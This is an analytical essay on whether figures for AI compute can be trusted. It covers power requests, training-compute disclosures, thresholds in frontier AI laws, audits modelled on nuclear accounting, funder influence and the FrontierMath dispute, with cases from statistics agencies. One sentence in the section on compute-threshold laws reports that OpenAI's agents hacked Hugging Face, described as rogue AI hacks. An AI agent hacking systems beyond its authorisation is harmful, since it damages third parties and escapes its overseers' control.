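Independent forecasts are much lower than developers' requests for power. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted more than 1,066 gigawatts of requests and expects utilities to supply about 28% of that, or 300 gigawatts, according to Techstrong IT. Utilities' own forecasts already exclude much of the excess. Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using 'unrealistically high load factors'* reports that utilities expect 90 gigawatts of new data-centre load by 2030, while independent analysts expect about 65. Utilities also assume the new sites will run at 96% of capacity on average. At 70%, the middle of Epoch AI's range for actual sites, 65 gigawatts of capacity would use about half as much electricity as the utilities predict.

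Chip sales provide a rough check on developers' requests for power, because developers can't inflate sales by filing more requests. If all 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 each used as much power as one of CoreWeave's H100s, they would need about 36 gigawatts, including cooling. American developers have requested 30 times that. The comparison can't show how many requests are false, because they include ordinary data centres and stretch years ahead, but it does show how much growth they would require if all were real.

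A utility has little reason to question a high forecast, since it usually earns a regulated return on what it builds. PJM buys commitments of future generating capacity to cover forecast demand, so a data centre that nobody builds can still raise household bills. Wiseman and McHale (2026) cite PJM's independent market monitor, which named data-centre growth as the main reason for recent conditions in the capacity market.

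Making requests more expensive seems to deter speculative ones. In Ohio, projected demand fell by 60% after opportunistic applications were removed, according to Catenaa's *'Phantom' Data Centers Skew US Power Forecasts* (2025). Other utilities now want larger deposits and collateral, and ERCOT has begun to assess proposals in groups to separate mature projects from speculative ones. But much of the demand is real. Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026) reports that the energy economist Severin Borenstein considers the queues an unreliable measure, but that the remaining demand still exceeds what the grid can handle.

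### Training compute

Outsiders can compare Huawei's output with its revenue, and grid requests with chip sales, but they have almost no evidence for checking a laboratory's statement about how much compute it used to train a model.

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic clarified that the number includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

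The public estimates had already become part of a political argument. Four days before Kaplan's article, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, attacked a proposed safety threshold of $10^{25}$ operations. He said it was about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which put those models at roughly $10^{27}$. Most of this year's Claude models exceed the threshold by less than a factor of ten.

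Outsiders usually estimate training compute with the formula

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (a model's internal numbers) that it uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. Laboratories rarely disclose either. In a comment on the LessWrong post, Vladimir Nesov explained how he had revised his estimate for a group of Claude models. He had assumed 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens for each, which gives $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. He now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives $7 \times 10^{25}$, about a quarter as much. Both guesses were reasonable before Anthropic's statement, and they fall on opposite sides of $10^{26}$.

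Even a perfect count of Anthropic's chips wouldn't show which of its models had crossed the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit rate would take about 2.9 million days to do that many operations. Anthropic had an estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so its whole fleet could do them in two and a half days. The company has corrected the public record on a model's training compute before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had told that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wouldn't count as a $10^{26}$ model.

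### Laws with compute thresholds

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. A company falls under the law once it has started training one such model, so Anthropic is probably covered through its largest models. Nesov notes that Mythos and Fable could be above the threshold. But the law requires developers to publish a safety report before releasing a new model only if that model is above the threshold, so several of this year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, may have been exempt. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but another developer might not.

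California depends on developers to report whether a model exceeds the state's compute threshold, and developers have some freedom in how they count the compute. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear under the law whether the large model's compute counts towards the smaller one's total. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained one of its models partly on data generated by a larger model.

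Even when a developer reports, the public may not learn much. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* exempts incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the state's public records law. A badly placed reporting threshold can also exclude incidents from reporting. The state said that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents this year didn't meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

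New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, which probably still covers most Claude models. Lowering the American threshold to that level would cover more models, including weaker ones, which Sacks objects to, and regulators would still depend on developers' figures. It would be better to attach more duties to quantities that others can check, such as a company's revenue or total compute. SB 53 already uses revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. California has a chance to reconsider the rest. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on safety standards and oversight in November.

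### Proposals to pace AI development

Some plans for an international slowdown rely on monitoring large clusters. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would let laboratories share algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. By the calculation above, about 33,000 H100s could do $10^{26}$ operations in three months. A cluster that size would be less than 0.2% of the world's AI compute, and Biden's reporting rule for clusters would have missed it. backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for such agreements, and another commenter concluded that a pause couldn't last as long because covert projects would be easier. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which may well be more than $10^{26}$. The amount they need is also a figure only the laboratories have.

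Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each laboratory measures this loss on its own data and in its own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Kaplan objects that loss can miss large gains in ability. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 149 on a general index of capability and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either and scores 137, so a limit on loss alone could have blocked it while allowing the more capable o3. This is a strong objection if the scores are right, but they come from Anthropic's internal version of the index.

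In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their compute among customers, safety work and research on new capabilities, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic already reports its own split and promises access for outside evaluators.

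Anthropic has a stake in these arguments because it prefers other measures to a limit on loss, and a low compute figure puts fewer of its models under the law. There is no particular reason to think the figure is false, and Anthropic published information it could have kept secret. But legislators who now rewrite their thresholds around the figure will be relying on a company they regulate.

### When the insider knows best

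Sources with a stake in the numbers still often have the best data. The American Gas Association's total was within 1% of the EIA's, and outside estimates of Claude's training compute seem to have been less accurate than Anthropic's own figure. On safety practices, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) similarly supports California's approach of letting companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. Expertise and independence are hard to combine in this field. One of the thirteen writers of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

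If a source's figure is off by $b$ on average and has a random error of typical size $s$, its typical total error is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + s^2}$$

An insider who slants a figure by 20% and has a random error of 5% is typically off by 21%. An unbiased outsider with a random error of 50% is typically off by 50%. For a single decision, an official choosing between them should use the insider's figure. But over many decisions, the outsider's errors partly cancel out, while the insider's keep favouring the same side.

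Bad independent data can do more harm than bad data from an interested party because people are less suspicious of it. Legislators discount what a chip maker says about its competitors, but they may accept a research group's number without asking how uncertain it is. Someone who believed the outside estimates would have expected a $10^{26}$ threshold to cover nearly every leading model.

Even a crude independent estimate can reveal a large exaggeration, as the satellite check on Colossus 2 did. The revenue check was also crude, but it cast doubt on Kessler's ceiling.

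The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) gets its figures on gas reserves from the companies that produce the gas, but the companies have to answer, the EIA writes the definitions, and neither the industry nor the energy secretary can stop publication. A law on training compute could work the same way. It could set a fixed rule for counting operations and require developers to file a report on every large model, whether or not it crosses a threshold, and to keep the records an inspector would need.

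## Auditing the figures and protecting the source from its funders and users

An inspector with those records could check one developer's return. To decide whether to trust a whole public data system, an auditor also has to find out how the office turns thousands of returns into a total, and whether a funder, a minister or a favoured customer could change that total or see it early.

### How an audit would work

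The best-developed precedent is nuclear accounting. The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, compares governments' records of their uranium and plutonium with what its inspectors find on site. An audit of compute figures could follow much the same procedure:

1. The office publishes its method, including the definition of each quantity, the date each return refers to and the way it fills gaps. The auditor reruns the calculation and should get the same total.
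2. The auditor traces a sample of entries back to invoices, delivery receipts and other original documents. These can stay confidential, but the auditor chooses which ones to see.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of sites and count the chips.
4. The auditor compares what sellers say they delivered with what buyers say they received. The IAEA does this for nuclear shipments and sends governments the results twice a year.
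5. The office logs every revision, with the old figure, the new one and the reason.
6. When better figures become available, somebody scores the old estimates against them.

A fairly small number of random visits can catch widespread cheating. Suppose 200 sites file returns and ten are false. The IAEA commonly plans its samples for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of finding at least one bad item, which here would take 5, 14 or 41 visits. If inspectors recognised only half of the false returns they came across, 41 visits would have about a two-thirds chance of finding one. If only one of the 200 returns were false, a 90% chance of finding it would take 180 visits, even if inspectors were certain to recognise it.

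Nuclear operators can also cheat by moving material between sites so that inspectors count it twice. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and sometimes inspects several plants at once to prevent it. At some fuel factories, operators file their data almost in real time and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice, so nobody can adjust the figures to fit the visit. Moving racks of AI servers is slow, but an operator with a month's warning could do it, so inspectors should give little notice and record serial numbers.

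An auditor can score a source's past estimates without sending inspectors. If the source has published 90% ranges for 20 quantities and the true values later come out, about 18 should lie inside the ranges. If only 14 do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because accurate 90% ranges would contain 14 or fewer of the values only about once in 90 times. The auditor needs the estimates as first published, because the source may have fitted later versions to the disclosed figures, as Epoch AI partly did with its count of Hopper chips.

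### What a gap of 60,000 chips means

Suppose manufacturers produce 1,000,000 chips in a year, starting with empty warehouses. By the end of the year, data centres have installed 820,000, companies hold 90,000 in stock and owners have scrapped 30,000. The material balance leaves

$$1{,}000{,}000 - 820{,}000 - 90{,}000 - 30{,}000 = 60{,}000$$

chips unaccounted for, or 6% of production. Smugglers may have taken them, or somebody may have miscounted. Which is more likely depends on the measurement error in the four figures. The table compares invented but plausible errors (standard deviations) for a system in which companies must report and for one that relies on outsiders' estimates.

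| | Number of chips | Error with company returns | Error with outside estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Installed | 820,000 | 16,400 | 82,000 |
| In stock | 90,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 |
| Scrapped | 30,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 60,000 | 22,000 | 133,000 |

Each error in the last row is the square root of the sum of the squares of the four errors above it, which assumes that those four are independent. Nuclear inspectors call this combined error $\sigma$ and traditionally treat a gap as significant if it exceeds $2\sigma$ or $3\sigma$.

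With outside estimates, the gap is less than $0.5\sigma$. A gap at least that large would occur about two-thirds of the time even if no chips were missing, so it is not evidence of missing chips. With company returns, the gap is $2.7\sigma$, which is significant under the looser rule but not under the stricter one.

The choice between the rules depends on how many false alarms the office can investigate. If it calculated a balance for each of ten chip models every quarter, the $2\sigma$ rule would raise nearly two false alarms a year and the $3\sigma$ rule about one every nine years. But the $3\sigma$ rule would miss a real loss of 66,000 chips half the time.

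Smaller gaps also matter if they are repeatedly in the same direction. A gap of 40,000 is only $1.8\sigma$, but four in a row add up to 160,000, or $3.6\sigma$ for the combined period if the errors are independent. A constant mistake in the method, such as forgetting spare chips, would produce the same pattern, so the auditor should check for such mistakes before accusing anyone. Timing could also explain a gap innocently. At a million chips a year, 60,000 is 22 days' production, so chips in transit for three weeks could account for the whole gap if neither the seller nor the buyer counted them as stock.

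The IAEA expects some gap between recorded and measured amounts of material that plants handle in bulk, such as powder or liquid, because no measurement is perfect. For items that inspectors can count one by one, the gap should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. AI chips can be counted this way, so a register of chip owners would allow the stricter test. Without a register, auditors have to allow for some gap, as they would with bulk material.

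An auditor also has to decide how large a loss would be dangerous. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone could make a nuclear explosive, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. It expects an error ($\sigma$) of about 1% in the material balance of a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. At a plant handling 8,000 kilograms a year, that would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone can't rule out a dangerous theft there, so inspectors also rely on seals and surveillance.

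Chip accounting would have a similar problem. If the significant quantity were 33,000 H100s, enough for $10^{26}$ operations in three months, the company returns above would be too inaccurate to reliably detect the loss of that many chips. To have a 90% chance of detecting the loss under the $3\sigma$ rule, the office would need to cut $\sigma$ from 22,000 H100s to about 7,700.

### Who pays, and who sees the figures first

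An auditor can establish that a figure is accurate today, but whether it will still be accurate in five years depends partly on who pays for it.

| Funding | Who pays | Who sees the figures first | How a funder could apply pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Investors and companies in the industry | Subscribers | Threatening to cancel a large contract |
| Charity | Donors | Usually everyone at once | Ending a grant or limiting it to certain topics |
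| Industry levy | Companies, by a fixed formula | Everyone, if the law requires it | Lobbying to abolish the levy |
| State | Taxpayers | Officials, then everyone at once | Cutting the budget or dismissing the head |

Subscriptions spread the pressure if there are many small customers, but early access is what most of them pay for.

Donations remove the need to sell early access, but they often replace many customers with one donor. The amounts listed on Epoch AI's funding page total about $50 million since 2022, and $47.8 million of that (96%) came from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving. The page omits small donations and gives no amount for one grant. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving has influenced the figures, but if it stopped giving, Epoch AI would have to find a new funder quickly or shrink.

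Epoch AI also does paid work for companies with a stake in its subject, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the investment firm Bridgewater. It looks for projects it can publish with full editorial control, and it has committed to disclosing sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. These are good rules, and a rule that no client sees an estimate before the public does would also help, especially when the client is an investment firm.

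Epoch AI owns some semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that gains on them would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge, but Epoch's estimates could move chip makers' share prices, so it would do better to hold a broad index fund.

An industry levy is harder for any one company to use as leverage, because payment is compulsory. The board that writes American accounting standards used to rely partly on contributions from the firms that had to follow them. A 2002 law replaced those contributions with a compulsory fee on listed companies, proportional to their market value. The fee for compute could be tiny. A levy of 0.01% on Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone would have raised $13 million in the three quarters to October 2025. Companies can still oppose a levy as a group. British potato and horticulture growers voted in 2021 to end theirs,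 which had paid for market data among other things, and the government scrapped it.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A funder can damage trust without changing any results, as Epoch AI found with FrontierMath, its test of advanced mathematics for AI models. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of the several hundred problems secret, because a model trained on the answers would get a misleadingly high score. It announced the test in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI said its new model, o3, had scored just over 25%, when earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

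In January 2025 a contractor complained publicly that OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath test and that many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems hadn't known. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed most of this. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name the sponsor. It asked for permission before the benchmark was announced in November, but got it only in time for the announcement of o3. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them more systematically.

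OpenAI had also agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally, according to an Epoch AI director's comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The 50 secret solutions were meant to check the models' scores without relying on this promise, but they weren't ready when OpenAI published o3's score. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was accurate but said "Epoch can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the secret set.

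Epoch AI published its own results in April 2025. The best model, a newer one from OpenAI, scored 15–19%, and o3 came third, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Both o3 and the set of problems had changed since December, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating. But by then outsiders could no longer test the original claim.

Errors in FrontierMath also lasted for up to a year and a half, probably in part because secrecy let few people see the problems. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revision log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original 350.

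Epoch AI handled the correction well. It warned users before it had finished the review, published the number of changes and kept the old version available. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models but the ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Fable 5 took first place, which suggests that OpenAI's access wasn't a decisive advantage by then. However, Epoch AI lists a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI among its collaborations, so OpenAI seems to have been involved in auditing a test that its own models take.

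Epoch AI has better arrangements for a newer test, FrontierMath: Open Problems. *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch AI launched the test in July 2026 and is its only owner. Mathematicians haven't solved the problems, so there are no answers to leak. Anyone can buy the programs that check solutions, although OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Buyers can privately test unlimited attempts, which may be a real advantage, but the public at least knows who has it.

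### Firing the statistician

Moving the data to a government office would remove the need for sponsors like OpenAI, but it would also give one government control of the only official figure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the country's employment and inflation figures, had an excellent reputation before August 1, 2025. That day it reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it sharply lowered its figures for May and June. Within hours, President Trump ordered that its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, be fired (Lichtenberg, 2025).

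Trump accused McEntarfer of faking the numbers but gave no evidence. The commissioner doesn't produce the job estimates and sees them only shortly before their release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). Large revisions are normal when employers send in late returns. An office that fears punishment for revising its figures might publish fewer revisions, which would make the data worse.

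McEntarfer was in the second year of a four-year term, but that did not protect her from dismissal. The president could presumably dismiss the head of the Energy Information Administration just as easily, even though that official has a legal right to publish without approval.

Trump then nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, on August 7, 2026. The jobs report released hours earlier contained the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing (Mutikani, 2026).

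There is no evidence that anyone has manipulated the data since the dismissal, and the BLS has continued to publish figures that embarrass the president. The agency has suffered more from a lack of staff and money. By one estimate, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. It cut the sample for consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown in 2025 also prevented it from surveying households in October, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*, Heidi Shierholz, a former chief economist at the Labor Department, said that whistleblowers would expose direct meddling, but that lost trust and resources might do more lasting harm.

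The practice of releasing figures to everyone at the same time has also weakened. Fortune (2026) reported that on a Thursday evening in January 2026, Trump posted an image with figures from the jobs report due at 8:30 the next morning. Presidents receive these figures early in confidence, and federal rules forbid officials to comment on them until 30 minutes after publication. Unlike a private tip, a public post gives everyone the same chance to trade on the figures, but it would still be safer if officials received them only minutes before the public.

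Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Value of Reliable Statistics* that preserving trust in the BLS is worth about $25 for every $1 of its budget. They measured how much an index of economic policy uncertainty rose after the dismissal, then used earlier research to convert the rise into lost output. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it could easily be far off. The effects of the dismissal are very hard to separate from those of the weak jobs report released the same day and the new tariffs Trump had ordered the evening before. Erica Groshen is also a former BLS commissioner. Even a tenth of their figure would justify spending more on protecting the agency.

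### Argentina's false inflation rate

Argentina's government falsified its statistics, and people outside the statistics agency exposed it. In January 2007, the government, embarrassed by high inflation, took control of the agency, INDEC, and fired the people who calculated the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 10% that year, while surveys found that people expected up to 30%.

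The economist Alberto Cavallo tested official inflation figures with software that recorded supermarkets' online prices every day. *Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) compared the results with official data for similar goods in five countries from October 2007 to March 2011. In Chile, online prices rose by 3.00% a year and official prices by 3.19%. In Venezuela, online prices rose by 27.43% and official prices by 29.38%. The two rates also matched fairly well in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, online prices rose by 20.14% a year, but the official rate was 8.38%.

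The results from the other four countries show that the method works, which makes this evidence convincing. Cavallo also tried a second Argentine supermarket, goods under price controls and a basket of 45 basic foods, and the gap remained. Dividing the online inflation rate by three closely reproduced the official index, so officials may simply have changed the total at the end. Cavallo's index used INDEC's weights for different types of goods, so it wasn't wholly independent, but it didn't use INDEC's prices, which were what mattered.

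In early 2011 the government also gave more than half a dozen private economic consultancies 48 hours to explain their methods or face fines, and INDEC, whose figures they were challenging, reviewed the answers, according to GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA*. Most economists stopped publishing their own estimates. Cavallo's project was based at MIT in the United States and collected its data over the internet, so the Argentine government couldn't interfere with it. A replacement for a public source is much safer if whoever controls the original has no power over it.

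After criticism from the International Monetary Fund, Argentina introduced a new inflation index in 2014. It put January inflation at 3.7%, over three times the official monthly rate a year earlier (Central Banking, *'Cornered' Argentina introduces new inflation index*). A new government suspended the index in December 2015. *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016* (Cavallo and Bertolotto, 2016) joined the official figures up to 2007 to online prices after that, so researchers still had a continuous series.

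INDEC regained much of its credibility, but politics still affects it. *In Argentina, inflation data row kindles fears of political meddling* (Miller, 2026) reports that its head, Marco Lavagna, resigned in February 2026 after the government delayed an update to the inflation method. In September a government spokesman accepted that the method needed updating but ruled it out because an election year was approaching, Ámbito's *INDEC* reported. Avoiding a change of method just before an election is defensible, but the government shouldn't make that decision.

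### One strong source or several

A second source costs money, requires companies to fill in more forms, and splits the few people who understand chip supply chains between offices. If two official figures disagree, each side in a contract or a political argument can choose the one it likes. These are good reasons to have one well-funded office that collects returns from everybody.

Splitting a fixed budget between two similar offices also gains little. Suppose the budget pays for 400 site visits, which would give a single office a typical error of 2%. Two offices making 200 visits each would have typical errors of 2.8%. Averaging their results would bring the error back to 2%, but only if running two offices cost no more than running one. Their results would typically differ by 4% through chance alone, so under a $2\sigma$ rule, a bias in one office would be detectable only if it were larger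 than about 8%.

A small check that uses different evidence is better value. Cavallo's prices cost a tiny fraction of what a traditional survey does, and they were good enough to reveal an error of 12 percentage points a year. Satellite images and permits can provide a similar check on compute figures. Coefficient Giving granted $2.74 million for Epoch AI's public data-centre tracker in March 2026, about an eighth of its general grant that October. The best arrangement is probably one strong office that counts chips and a much smaller group, with a different funder, that estimates them from buildings and electricity. The small group needs guaranteed funding because it will look like a waste of money as long as its estimates agree with the office's count.

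A ready replacement matters more when missing data can't be recovered later. Nobody can go back and ask households whether they had a job in October 2025. But invoices and most chips will still exist next year, so a new office could reconstruct a missing quarter of chip counts, although too late for anyone who needed the figure at the time.

### A checklist for readers

A reader can apply five tests to any figure for AI compute:

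- Two physically separate lines of evidence support it. Sales records and cooling equipment count as two, but two reports that both start from Nvidia's revenue count as one.
- No contributor or funder has a veto. Warning signs include a contract that requires a sponsor's permission to publish, a single donor that provides nearly all the money, and a minister who can dismiss the head at will. An owner who trades on the figure, as DRW could with Silicon Data's indexes, deserves the same suspicion.
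- Everyone gets it at the same time, including paying clients. If officials see it early, a published rule says who they are and how early.
- The method is open, and an auditor can inspect any inputs that have to stay secret.
- Somebody could replace the source if it failed. Another organisation has the past data and the code, and it has the money and legal access to collect the next round.
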